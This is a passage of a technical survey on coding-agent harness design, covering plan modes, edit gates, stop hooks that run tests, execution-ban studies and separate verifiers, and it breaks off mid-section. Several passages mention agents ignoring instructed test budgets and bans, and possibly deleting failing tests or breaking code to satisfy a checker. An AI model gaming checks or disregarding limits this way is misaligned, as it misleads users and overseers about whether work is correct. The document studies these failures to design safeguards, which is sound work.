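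Only the 11.6-point gain for Nemotron-3 30B on SWE-bench Verified is statistically significant. Each setting ran once per task, and the drops for the two strongest models on Terminal-Bench are one and two tasks out of 89. The list more clearly saved money for these two models, cutting the cost on SWE-bench Verified by about 30% for Nemotron-3 550B and 32% for Mistral.

The list kept the weakest model, Nemotron-3 30B, working for longer. Its median run on SWE-bench Verified lasted 5 turns without the list and 40 turns with it. Without the list, 58.4% of runs ended while the agent was still looking for the relevant code. Adding the list cut the share of runs that ended without an edit from 68.6% to 27.8%, but the share that edited a file and still failed rose from 18.0% to 47.0%. The list made this model far more likely to act, but that doesn't mean the model inspected the code before acting.

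The two strongest models almost always reached an edit even without the list, and with it they skipped many of the later checks, as the first section described. They may have treated a fully ticked list as a reason to stop. In Fan and colleagues' failure labels, the number of unresolved runs in which the agent found the right lines but wrote a faulty patch rose with the list, from 92 to 111 for Nemotron-3 550B and from 86 to 94 for Mistral. Some of the skipped checks might have caught those patches, although run-to-run variation could also explain the increase.

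A to-do list of this kind is therefore a poor way to force inspection. It could work if each item named a file to view or a command to run, and the harness marked the item completed only once that action appeared in the trajectory. The list would then work much like ECLoop's conditions, and could omit callers in the same way.

An older result from OpenAI fits the pattern for the weakest model. The *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, from April 2025, reports that prompting the model to plan explicitly between tool calls raised its pass rate on SWE-bench Verified by 4%, without specifying whether this means percentage points. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives the model's score as 54.6%. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so it doesn't work through a problem internally before it answers. The instruction made it do some of that work in its visible output. A model that already reasons before each call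 has less to gain, so the 4% is a poor guide to current models.

### Whether agents follow the plan

Many harnesses also put a fixed workflow in the system prompt. The workflow in SWE-agent, a research harness, is to navigate the code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 SWE-agent runs by four models to see how closely agents follow such a plan when nothing enforces it. They removed the plan, dropped or added single phases, changed the order, or repeated the plan every five steps.

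Their compliance score combines three measures, each between 0 and 1:

PC = (PPC · POC · PPF)^(1/3)

PPC is the share of the plan's phases that occur at least once in the run. POC is the share that fall in the longest sequence of phases whose first occurrences follow the plan's order. PPF is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases in the plan and the run combined, so it falls below 1 when the agent enters a phase outside the plan.

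In the `parse_date` run from the first section, the agent listed the files, overwrote `dates.py` from memory, called the new function once and finished. If the call counts as validation, the run contains three of the four phases in the right order, so PPC and POC are both 0.75, PPF is 1, and PC is about 0.83. The score is high despite two unverified actions because listing files is enough to count as navigation, even if the agent never opens the file it changes.

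All four models solved fewer tasks without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which followed much of the workflow without being told to, and larger for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which often went straight from navigating the code to writing a patch. The models also overrode instructions. When Liu and colleagues put the patch before the reproduction step in the plan, Devstral-small still tended to reproduce the bug first.

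Repeating the plan every five steps improved success for all the models, though it improved compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. This supports keeping a plan in view, as Fan and colleagues' harness does on every turn. The two studies' findings on stronger models seem to conflict, but Liu and colleagues removed the workflow, while Fan and colleagues removed the model's own to-do list. Both groups in Fan and colleagues' study still had a short workflow in the system prompt, which included instructions to explore, read before editing and run focused checks.

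Agents often did worse with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan. GPT-5 mini, for example, did much worse when the plan omitted validation, even though it often validated its patches when it had no plan. DeepSeek-R1 wrote malformed tool calls in 349 runs where the plan omitted the reproduction phase, so its drop is weak evidence about planning.

The standard plan also caused some failures. Across the four models, 96 task results were successes without the plan and failures with it, and 31 of these differences held up when Liu and colleagues repeated the runs. In the cases they inspected, the plan led the agent to write an incorrect reproduction test and then keep changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though possibly because it had seen the fix in training. A plan that requires a reproduction therefore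 needs the validity checks from the previous section.

### Reading before the editing tools become available

In a read-only plan mode, the harness makes editing impossible until the agent has finished planning.

1. The harness gives the model tools to read files, search and list directories, and no tools that write.
2. The agent explores the repository and may ask the user questions.
3. The agent presents a plan, and the user approves it or asks for changes.
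4. The harness restores the editing tools, and the agent carries out the plan.

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a study of a plan mode for spreadsheet agents, reports that Claude Code, VS Code, Cursor and Cline all have a read-only mode that the user switches on and off.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an earlier design in which the agent sometimes failed to switch out of plan mode, and someone had to intervene before it could edit anything. The replacement gives the planning to a subagent with only read-only tools, so the planner cannot attempt a write and the main agent never changes mode. The main agent calls `present_plan` to show the user the plan, and can start the planner again if a failing test reveals a deeper problem.

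A planner needs a shell to run a reproduction script, but an ordinary shell also lets it change source files, so the planning phase is no longer read-only. A harness can solve this by mounting the source read-only and giving the planner a separate scratch directory for scripts.

With a separate planner, the editing agent also starts without the code that the planner read. In *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* (2026), the agent's locator phase ends with a call to `commit_plan`. An editor then starts with a fresh history containing only the plan. The editor's instructions are to reread the relevant snippets and watch for related code that the plan missed. Like any subagent, the editor needs its own table of read files.

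A read-only phase prevents edits before the plan, but it doesn't ensure that the agent reads the right files. An agent could open `dates.py`, write a one-line plan and start editing without knowing about `report.py`. No known trial isolates the effect of a read-only phase on a coding agent's patches. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), which examined plan files in open-source repositories, calls their effect on outcomes the most pressing open question. It suggests comparing merge times and revert rates for changes with and without a plan file in one Salesforce project.

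### Interrupting the first edit

*PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method and comes closer to answering the question. The agent investigates freely until it first tries to edit a source file. The harness then blocks the edit and sends the task and the record of the investigation to a separate planner model, which has no tools. The planner returns one plan giving the likely cause, the code to change and the reason for the change, and the agent continues with its history intact. After that, the harness stops blocking edits, so the agent may send the same edit again.

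In 500 recorded runs by Qwen3-Coder-30B, the median first source edit came 60% of the way through the run. A plan requested at that point can draw on much more evidence than one requested on the first turn. Patel and colleagues found that interrupting earlier gave the planner too little information, while interrupting later meant undoing changes already made.

With Qwen3-Coder-30B as the agent and GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner, the method raised the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 50.2% to 65.0%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, the rate rose from 28.3% to 43.0%. Planning cost $26.13 for the 500 Verified tasks, about five cents each, and the agent used 5.3% fewer tokens. A method that reviews the run at intervals resolved 67.6%, a difference that could be due to chance, but its planner cost $231.71.

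The improvement seems to come from the stronger model's advice rather than the pause. Patel and colleagues restarted failed runs just before the first source edit and gave the agent different kinds of help.

| Help given at the restart | Qwen3-Coder-30B, of 223 failures | Devstral-small, of 174 failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 solved (4.0%) | 14 solved (8.0%) |
| A request to reconsider its reasoning | 13 (5.8%) | 17 (9.8%) |
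| A plan from the agent's own model | 12 (5.4%) | 20 (11.5%) |
| A plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 (13.9%) | 29 (16.7%) |
| A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 (35.4%) | 53 (30.5%) |

A weak planner can also do harm. Of 178 tasks that Qwen3-Coder-30B had originally solved, 10 failed after a restart with no plan, 10 after a restart with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, and 26 after a restart with plans from Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a model of similar size to the agent. Most ordinary plan modes use the same model to plan and to act, and these restarts suggest that such a plan adds little at this point in a run. They don't test whether a mandatory planning phase from the start would make the model read more.

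This gate would not have saved the `parse_date` run. The agent tried to overwrite `dates.py` after listing the files, so the planner would have received the issue and three file names, and without tools it could not have found the `.strip()` call or the caller. The gate also applies only to the file editor. Thirteen of Qwen3-Coder-30B's original successes included no editor request for a source file, so the agent must have made those fixes through the shell. As in the other trials, Patel and colleagues measured task success and did not count unverified edits.

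### Comparing declared changes with the actual ones

A harness can check a plan against the result if the plan states exactly what will change. *Harness Handbook* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that writes such plans when modifying the source code of agent harnesses. The handbook is an index, built partly by program analysis and partly by a model, that links each behaviour of the software to the code responsible for it. The planner uses the index to find candidate locations, then reads the actual source code.

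The planner can't edit files. It produces edit blocks, each with a file, a location, the exact current text and the replacement. Its instructions are to copy the current text from what it has just read, never from memory, and to include enough surrounding lines to make the passage unique. Edits to the same file must not overlap, since an earlier replacement would make the text in a later block out of date. The plan ends with a list of every function it modifies, adds or removes. A renamed function counts as one removal and one addition.

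A plan for the `parse_date` bug would look roughly like this:

```
EDIT 1   file: dates.py   where: parse_date
old:     return datetime.strptime(text.strip(), "%Y-%m-%d").date()
new:     text = text.strip()
         if not text:
             return None
         return datetime.strptime(text, "%Y-%m-%d").date()

EDIT 2   file: report.py   where: due_label
old:         return parse_date(row["due"]).strftime("%d %b")
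new:         due = parse_date(row["due"])
             return due.strftime("%d %b") if due else "no date"

{"will_modify": ["dates.parse_date", "report.due_label"],
 "will_add": [], "will_remove": []}
```

A separate agent, the executor, applies the blocks. It can read, write and search within files, but it has no shell and can't list directories, which limits how far it can depart from the plan. It tries each replacement first and reads the source only if the old text doesn't match. It then checks the files it changed and runs a syntax check if the project has one configured.

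A failed match means the planner was wrong about the current code. If the planner had left out `.strip()`, the first block would fail, and the executor would have to repair the plan without the reasoning behind it. Sending the mismatch back to the planner would be safer. The harness can also test every old passage before execution starts and reject the plan if any doesn't occur exactly once.

After execution, the harness compares the repository before and after the edits. Wang and colleagues treat this difference as the factual record and use the declared list only to check whether the executor followed the plan. The comparison takes a few lines:

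```python
def compare(plan, before, after):
    old, new = functions(before), functions(after)   # name -> source text
    actual = {
        "will_modify": {f for f in old.keys() & new.keys() if old[f] != new[f]},
        "will_add": new.keys() - old.keys(),
        "will_remove": old.keys() - new.keys(),
    }
    return {kind: {"undeclared": actual[kind] - set(plan[kind]),
                   "not done": set(plan[kind]) - actual[kind]}
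            for kind in actual}
```

This version ignores code outside functions, such as constants and configuration files, so a harness should also compare the list of changed files.

| What happens | Result of the comparison | Report with a blank date |
|---|---|---|
| The executor makes both edits | No difference | Prints "no date" |
| The executor changes only `parse_date` | `due_label` not done | Crashes |
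| The executor makes both edits and adds a helper function | Helper undeclared | Prints "no date" |
| The plan declares only `parse_date`, and the executor changes it | No difference | Crashes |

This check catches an executor that departs from the plan, but it misses an incomplete plan that the executor follows exactly, as the last row shows.

Wang and colleagues' handbook is meant to fill this gap. For each piece of shared state, it lists every place in the code that reads or writes it, and its instructions require the plan to account for every place found through the handbook. In one example, the request was to make an agent confirm three times that a task was complete before grading. The handbook's entry for the relevant flag pointed the planner to the main loop, the code that sets the flag at the start, and the code that resets it for each run. The planner then confirmed all three in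 the source.

Their experiment compared plans written with and without the handbook, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 30 change requests for each of two harnesses, Codex and the much smaller Terminus-2. Three models judged the plans. Plans written with the handbook won 38.3% of the comparisons on Codex and lost 28.3%, and on Terminus-2 they won 45.6% and lost 26.7%. The rest were ties. With the handbook, the planner also used 12.7% fewer tokens on Codex and 8.6% fewer on Terminus-2, not counting the tokens used to build the handbook.

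Even after a read-only search, a plan can target entirely the wrong files. Without the handbook, 37.0% of the Codex plans had no file in common with a reference plan by Claude Opus 4.8. With the handbook, the figure fell to 14.8%. When the reference plan was by GPT-5.5, the figure was 21.4% with or without the handbook. The reference plans are other models' opinions about where to edit and may be wrong.

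Both groups in this experiment planned before editing, so the experiment measures the value of the handbook, not of the protocol. Wang and colleagues scored only the plans and did not test the edited code. They also don't report how often the executor departed from the declared changes, which the harness could count on every run with almost no extra work.

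## Requiring test runs before the agent may finish

Edits can match a plan exactly and the program can still crash, as `report.py` does when the plan leaves it out. To catch this, a harness can follow each edit with a fast checker that analyses the code without executing it. When the agent tries to finish, a stop hook can run the tests and send the agent back to work if any fail.

### Diagnostics after each edit

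The simplest checkers find syntax errors and names that the code uses but never defines. If the agent deletes the `datetime` import while rewriting `dates.py`, the checker reports that `datetime` is undefined, and the agent can restore the import on its next turn.

A type checker such as pyright can find more. Once `parse_date` returns `None` for blank text, the checker can report that `due_label` calls `strftime` on a value that might be `None`, which is the crash the agent missed in the first section. But it has to examine `report.py`, a file the agent never touched. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026) shows how this can fail with a language server, the program that supplies code editors with errors, definitions and references. In one test, the server still found only one reference after 40 seconds, but found 14 once the harness had opened every source file. It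 gave no warning that the first answer was incomplete.

An old project may produce hundreds of warnings that have nothing to do with the edit. The coding harness described in *openJiuwen* (2026) ranks the messages, removes duplicates, and limits the number per file and in total. A harness can also run the checker before the edit and return only the new messages, so that the agent doesn't start repairing unrelated code.

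In Claude Code, a PostToolUse hook on the editing tools can run the checker. To catch edits made through the shell, Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* suggests also running the hook after shell commands and having it list the changed files with `git status --porcelain`.

The measured benefits are small, and the trials don't isolate the effect of diagnostics. *SWE-Master* (2026) gave MiniMax-M2.1 a full set of language-server tools. The resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 68.4% to 70.4%, and the average run fell from 82 turns to 77. The two-point gain is within the usual variation between runs, and the agent could also use the tools to look up definitions and callers. *LintEval* (2026) gave three models three rounds of messages from a linter, a program that flags errors and poor style. The models removed more of the flagged problems, but the share of their code that still worked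 fell slightly. An agent can break working code to satisfy a checker, so the harness should label style warnings as optional.

### A stop hook that runs the tests

The sketch below shows the logic of a stop hook in simplified Python.

```python
LIMIT = 3

def on_stop(session):
    if not source_files_changed(session):
        return allow()                    # the agent only answered a question
    result = run(TEST_COMMAND, timeout=480)
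    new_failures = result.failed - session.failed_at_start
    if result.completed and result.tests_run > 0 and not new_failures:
        return allow()
    session.blocks += 1
    if session.blocks > LIMIT:
        write_report(result)              # tell the user what still fails
        return allow()
    return block("Tests failed or did not run:\n" + tail(result.output))
```

The first check is there because Claude Code's Stop event occurs whenever the agent finishes responding, even if it has only asked the user a question. The hook also needs a list of the tests that failed before the agent started, or one old failure would block every run.

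The 480-second timeout stops the tests before Claude Code stops the hook. By default, Claude Code ends a command hook after ten minutes and then lets the agent finish, so without the timeout a slow test suite would disable the gate unnoticed.

The hook needs its own counter to limit retries. Anthropic recommends that a stop hook check a field called `stop_hook_active` and exit without blocking if an earlier block sent the agent back to work. A hook that does this blocks only once, so the agent can then finish with the tests still failing. Without the check, Claude Code's own limit of eight consecutive blocks may never apply, because an agent that edits something after every block keeps resetting the count. Each hook call starts a new program, so the hook has to store its count in a file named after the session.

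After the limit, the hook should show the user what still fails. *TestObligationEnforcer*, a stop hook from a small personal project, writes a review document before it lets the session end. It also separates changed files that have no tests from files whose tests the agent hasn't run.

A gate can also miss errors it should catch. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a release test that never read the exit code of the program it tested. When the program crashed and printed nothing, the test accepted the empty output as valid. To guard against this, the sketch requires that at least one test ran, and whoever installs the hook should try it once on deliberately broken code. In another case from the paper, a failing test step ended the job before the type checker ran, so nobody saw the type errors. Running the fast checks first avoids this.

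The agent might also pass the gate by deleting a failing test. To prevent this, the hook can run the test files as they stood at the start of the session, in a separate copy of the repository.

Some harnesses only send a message when the agent tries to stop, without running anything. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tests gates that send one such message and then accept the agent's next attempt. One version prompts the agent to reread its changes. Another prompts it to run them and adds that "Re-reading the code, or finding nothing wrong, is NOT evidence". Some versions also send the message after 80% of the time limit, in case the agent runs out of time before trying to stop. The agent can ignore any of these messages, whereas the hook in the sketch runs the tests itself. The hook also saves tokens, because the test output enters the model's input only when something fails.

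### Which tests to run

The hook can run the project's existing tests, tests the agent wrote during the run, or tests a person supplied for the task, and each kind can give misleading results.

Existing tests mostly show whether the patch broke something that used to work. They usually passed while the bug was there, so they seldom show that the agent has fixed it. A correct fix can also fail them. If `test_dates.py` has a test expecting a `ValueError` for blank text, the fix the user asked for will fail it, and the hook will push the agent to restore the crash. The refusal message should therefore let the agent explain that a test contradicts the request, and the hook can pass that explanation to the user.

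If an agent misunderstands the issue, the tests it writes can contain the same mistake. *REAgent* (2026) checked model-written tests against the official fixes in three benchmarks. A test counted as correct if it reproduced the bug, passed once the fix was in place, and came with regression tests that always passed. Only 12.97% of the tests were correct when the model wrote them without guidance. With REAgent's method, the average was between 23.44% and 46.41%, depending on the benchmark and model.

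Repeating such checks doesn't make them more effective. Mohsin and colleagues had an agent verify its own patch several times, and it changed no code in 78 to 85% of these passes. The agent resolved 36.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 37.8% for a version that made one attempt, and took about 4.6 times as many steps.

Tests supplied by a person are the best guide to what that person wants, but they cover only the cases the person thought of. If the agent can read them, it can write code that works only for those cases. Such tests can also reject correct solutions, as some in SWE-bench do.

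*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a stricter condition that a stop hook could also use. The condition accepts only a successful test run in the real project directory and ignores tests the agent wrote. It also checks how the agent combined its shell commands, because a command such as `pytest; echo done` ends with exit code 0 even if every test fails. A run that meets this condition may still not exercise the bug, according to the paper.

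### What happened when agents could not run code

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents gain from running code in *To Run or Not to Run*. They first analysed 7,745 public runs from the SWE-bench leaderboards, covering four agents and twelve models. The agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task, ranging from 2.0 for GPT-5.2 in mini-swe-agent to 18.7 for Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

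About 58% of the test runs succeeded, and runs late in a session succeeded more often than early ones. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because the agents came to understand the problem better and wrote better tests. Another reason is that early runs often reproduce the bug and are meant to fail.

They then ran an experiment with 200 tasks, the first 100 from SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 from SWE-bench Verified. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort, and the open-source harness OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker open model. Each agent attempted each task under five settings, for a total of 3,000 attempts:

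- **Banned.** The prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the project's dependencies were not installed. The agent could still read files, search and run simple Python commands.
- **Budget of one.** The prompt allowed one point, with a test run costing 1 point and a script 0.3.
- **Budget of three.** The same, with three points.
- **Cost reminder.** The agent could run anything, but the prompt said that each run had a cost.
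- **Unlimited.** The prompt set no limit.

The table gives the resolve rate in each setting. Each figure is also the number of tasks solved out of 100.

| Agent and benchmark | Banned | Budget of one | Budget of three | Cost reminder | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 61% | 62% | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 64% | 65% | 67% | 67% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 68% | 69% | 71% | 73% |
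| Codex, Verified | 73% | 72% | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7% | 14% | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13% | 17% | 11% | 13% | 14% |

For the two commercial agents, the ban lowered the resolve rate by an average of 1.25 points, which was not statistically significant. The outcome differed in only 37 of the 400 pairs of attempts, with the agent succeeding only with unlimited runs in 21 and only under the ban in 16. Those counts give a rough 95% interval from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 4.2, so the ban may have done no harm or may have made the agents fail a few more tasks in every hundred.

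The savings depended heavily on the agent.

| Agent and benchmark | Tokens, banned | Tokens, unlimited | Minutes, banned | Minutes, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 69,000 | 158,000 | 8.9 | 17.1 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 63,000 | 167,000 | 9.6 | 20.6 |
| Codex, Lite | 409,000 | 473,000 | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| Codex, Verified | 539,000 | 544,000 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 196,000 | 266,000 | 9.8 | 17.2 |
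| OpenCode, Verified | 109,000 | 337,000 | 6.7 | 20.5 |

Claude Code used 56 to 62% fewer tokens under the ban and took 48 to 54% less time. Codex used 1 to 14% fewer tokens and took at most 8% less time, probably because it ran few tests anyway. With no limit, it started a test command a little over three times per task, compared with about nine times for Claude Code. The ban also means that nobody has to maintain a working installation of every project, which the table doesn't account for.

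### How strict the ban was

The ban's effect depended partly on whether the agent obeyed it. Codex almost never tried to run a test, but Claude Code tried about 0.8 times per task. Some attempts failed because of missing packages, but 0.36 to 0.39 runs per task still produced a pass or fail result. With no limit, Claude Code got about five such results per task.

Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified experiment, using Claude Code's own settings to block the test commands. Claude Code solved 63 tasks, compared with 67 when it could run anything. On the 84 Verified tasks where it had fully obeyed the original ban, its solve rate was 4.8 points lower with the ban. Both drops could be due to chance on so few tasks. On the 82 Lite tasks where it had obeyed the ban, the drop was 1.2 points. Only one of the six combinations of agent and benchmark, Codex on Verified, passed the study's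 formal test for a difference of less than five points.

Claude Code also ignored the budgets. When told it had one test run, it started about six per task, so its results in the middle columns mostly show how it reacts to a warning about cost. Codex kept much closer to its budgets, starting about 1.2 test commands per task with a budget of one and about 2.5 with a budget of three.

### Why running tests added so little

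Lin and colleagues looked for explanations in the tasks that had the same result with and without the ban, starting with how well the agent located the bug. On the tasks that Claude Code solved both ways, it edited at least one correct file 97.4% of the time with unlimited runs and 98.3% under the ban. It ran code before its first edit in 55% of these tasks, but only 80 of the 164 runs gave a useful clue such as a file name or line number. On the 46 tasks where it got a useful clue, it found the right file 93.5% of the time, compared with 95.7% on the same tasks under the ban.

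Many fixes also took only one edit. Across all tasks, Claude Code made a single edit in 66% of runs under the ban and 54% without it, while Codex did so in 58% and 60.5%, respectively. In those runs, the tests confirmed the patch or failed to find a fault in it, and didn't lead to a change.

Passing tests were also weak evidence that a patch was correct. Among failed tasks on which the agent had tested its patch, its own tests passed at least once in 81% of cases for Claude Code and 100% for Codex. These shares are approximate, because the totals behind them don't match the study's count of tasks that failed both ways. Some passes may have come before the last edit, and some patches may have been correct, since SWE-bench's hidden tests sometimes reject valid solutions. Still, a stop hook that checks only whether the agent's own tests pass would have accepted most of these patches. A hook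 that only requires a test run would also have changed little, because both agents had already tested their patches on about 95% of the failed tasks.

The analysis is limited because tasks that the agent solved both with and without running code didn't require running it, so the agent would be expected to find the right file either way. The 21 tasks that the commercial agents solved only when they could run code are more useful, but the study doesn't describe what they had in common.

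Lin and colleagues checked whether execution helped more on larger fixes. They grouped the Verified tasks by the number of separate blocks of code in the official fix. On tasks with one block, Claude Code solved 79.0% with unlimited runs and 72.6% under the ban. On tasks with four or more, it solved 23.1% with unlimited runs and 46.2% under the ban. They conclude that execution does not help more on complex bugs, but the last group has only 13 tasks, and a difference of three solved tasks is too small to settle the question.

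### The weaker open model

OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did best when the prompt allowed one test run. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the model's context window of 65,000 tokens, which test output can fill. The agent produced a patch on 74 Lite tasks and 76 Verified tasks with one run, compared with 50 and 56 with unlimited runs.

But the model did not keep to the budget. On Lite, it started 12.9 test commands per task when told it had one, compared with 10.7 when it had no limit. It also used more tokens (364,000 compared with 266,000). So the result doesn't show that a single test run is the right amount for a weak model. The prompt improved its results in some other way, perhaps by making it edit sooner, and a harness that enforced one run might not reproduce the gain.

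This model also failed differently from the commercial agents. It tested its patch in about half of the tasks that failed both ways, and only 11% of those tested patches ever passed one of its own tests. A stop hook could at least show the user that such a patch doesn't work.

### Asking agents to write more or fewer tests

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) covers the new test files that agents write, not test runs in general. It analyses 3,000 public runs of mini-swe-agent by six models on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote a new test file in 2.4% of its runs and solved 71.8% of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote one in 97.6% of its runs and solved 63.4%. This comparison can't show whether writing tests helps, because the models differ in many other ways.

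They therefore reran four of the models on all 500 tasks with a changed prompt, telling two to write at least one new test file and the other two to write none. The other changes in the table are per task.

| Model | Instruction | Runs with a new test file | Tasks solved | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 2.4% → 95.6% | 359 → 359 | +9.0% | +19.8% |
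| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 62.0% → 97.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 97.6% → 30.2% | 317 → 304 | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 88.4% → 14.6% | 300 → 291 | −32.9% | −14.0% |

None of the changes in tasks solved is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved, so writing tests gave it no net benefit. It also used about a fifth more output tokens. The small changes in Gemini's token use could be due to chance.

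Together, the two models that stopped writing tests solved 22 fewer tasks in 1,000 attempts. A rough 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.6 percentage points to a loss of 5.0, similar to the interval for the ban on running code. Both studies are consistent with a loss of a point or two, with large savings for some models. Chen and colleagues avoid calling the two conditions equivalent.

Their experiment restricted agents less than the ban did, because an agent that wrote no test file could still run the project's tests or try a line of code in the shell. Each condition ran only once per task, and some of the original runs used older releases of mini-swe-agent.

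The contents of the test files also matter for a stop hook. Across the five models that wrote enough files to analyse, Chen and colleagues counted 44,196 statements that print a value and 8,796 assertions. Printing a value helps an agent explore the code, but a print statement doesn't fail when the value is wrong. If a hook runs a file that mostly prints values and checks only the exit code, it will accept almost any patch that doesn't crash. The hook should count assertions, or run only tests that failed before the fix.

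### Instructions to write the test first

In test-driven development, the programmer writes a test, sees it fail, writes just enough code to make it pass, and then tidies up the code. Some agent prompts use a similar order. For example, *TDD-Agent* (2026) prompts the model to design three to five test cases and work out each expected result step by step before writing any code.

*TDD Governance for Multi-Agent Code Generation via Prompt Engineering* (2026) describes a harness that enforces the order of test-driven development. It blocks code generation until a test has failed, runs the tests after each change, and undoes a refactoring edit if a test fails. It also forbids the agent to change the tests while refactoring, which would be the easiest way around the rule.

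Instructions alone have a poor record on repository tasks. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a study of AGENTS.md files, which hold a project's standing instructions to agents. The study found that these instructions could make agents run more tests without helping them resolve more issues. The GPT-5.2 result above is similar, although that prompt didn't say when to write the test.

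Some evidence suggests that agents need to read code carefully as well as test it. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) tests DeskCheck, a system that makes the model trace by hand what the code does with specific inputs. On tasks from SWE-bench Pro, DeskCheck with MiniMax-M3 resolved 68%. A version without this tracing, which still wrote and ran tests, resolved 53%, the same as mini-swe-agent. In the `parse_date` task, tracing a blank date through `due_label` would expose the crash without any test.

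### Stopping an agent that has tested enough

A harness can use the same test results to determine when to end a run. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) found that agents often keep checking patches that already work. When an agent's own test first passed, the harness asked whether it would submit now. The agent agreed in only 6 to 7% of 439 cases. In 61 to 72% of the cases where it carried on, the patch already passed the hidden tests.

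Telling the agent to submit as soon as the relevant tests passed cut the cost by 8.4% on 115 recent tasks. A harness rule that counted passing tests and then ended the run saved a further 36%. In SWE-agent, such a rule cut the cost by 54.2% but lowered the resolve rate by 2.8 points.

Stopping at the first pass is also risky, because 28 to 39% of the patches the agent continued to check were still wrong at that point. A harness could instead stop the agent after several passes and then run the project's full test suite once, outside the model's context. That would still protect against broken code and avoid most of the tokens agents spend reading test output. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested this combination.

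### Tasks that need execution

Agents can easily do without running code on SWE-bench because its repositories are public and well known, and 62 of the 100 Verified tasks in Lin and colleagues' experiment needed a fix in only one block of code. Lin and colleagues argue that memory from training doesn't explain their result, but their two arguments don't rule it out. The first is that agents rarely wrote the same patch with and without the ban on running code. The patches were identical in 24% of cases for Claude Code, 1% for Codex and 14% for OpenCode. But a model can remember where a bug was without reciting the fix. The second is that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's training data ends before Verified appeared, but Verified is a selection from the 2023 SWE-bench, whose fixes were already public on GitHub.

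Both studies used models that have since been replaced. A stronger model might need tests even less on fixes like these, or might take on longer tasks where small mistakes build up and only a test run finds them.

Requiring an agent to run its code is easiest to justify when the answer is the program's output. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) separates benchmarks like SWE-bench, where the agent modifies code, from those that grade the numerical output of the agent's code, such as tasks that reproduce published results. For example, an agent has to train a model before it can report the model's accuracy. Lin and colleagues add two other cases for execution, performance problems that need measurement and security flaws that appear only when the program runs. Test runs are probably also worth requiring for code that uses unfamiliar libraries, since the model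 can't rely on its memory of how they behave.

A stop hook can check more than whether the tests pass. If a user asks how many records in a table have no due date, the hook can check that the number in the agent's final message appears in the output of a command the agent ran. If it doesn't, the agent may have guessed, and the hook can send the agent back to run the query.

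## Adding a separate verifier

A stop hook can run every test in the project and still accept a patch that breaks something no test covers, such as the report with a blank date. A separate verifier can catch this by checking the callers of `parse_date`. But a verifier can also flag a problem that doesn't exist, and the agent may break a correct patch trying to fix it.

### Who does the checking

Verifiers differ in how much they share with the agent that did the work.

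| Verifier | What it receives | What it returns | After an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent in the same conversation | The whole history, including the agent's reasoning | Comments, or a new edit straight away | The agent revises its own work |
| The same model in a fresh session | Only what the harness sends, such as the issue and the patched repository | A verdict and a list of faults | The harness passes the list to the agent, which revises |
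| A different model | The same | The same, or a corrected version | The agent revises, or the harness takes the corrected version |
| A program, such as a test command | The patched code | An exit code and output | The harness passes the output to the agent, which revises |

When the agent in the `parse_date` run reviews its work in the same conversation, its history still contains the claim that nothing else changes. Song (2026) argues in *Cross-Context Review* that such a history anchors the model to its earlier decisions, so it defends them instead of checking them. A program has no such history, but it can check only what someone has written it to check.

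A verifier run as a separate model call is independent only if the harness doesn't give it the first agent's conversation. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou et al., 2026) describes a runtime that can start a second agent with either a copy of the first agent's conversation or only a short task description. A verifier needs the short description, so the harness should give it the issue text and access to the patched repository, but not the first agent's closing message.

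Their instructions for a verifier are a good model. The verifier breaks the agent's claim into parts it can check, and runs at least one independent check of the central claim if it can. It then returns a single verdict and a report that names the checks it ran and those it couldn't run. It isn't allowed to repair the work. For the `parse_date` patch, the verifier checks the claim "nothing else changes" against each caller. It searches for callers, runs `due_label` on a blank date, sees the `AttributeError` and rejects the patch.

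### When a verifier raises the success rate

Suppose the agent succeeds on a share *p* of tasks without a verifier. Four more rates determine what the verifier adds:

- *s*, the detection rate, is the share of failed attempts to which the verifier objects.
- *r*, the repair rate, is the share of those attempts that the agent then fixes.
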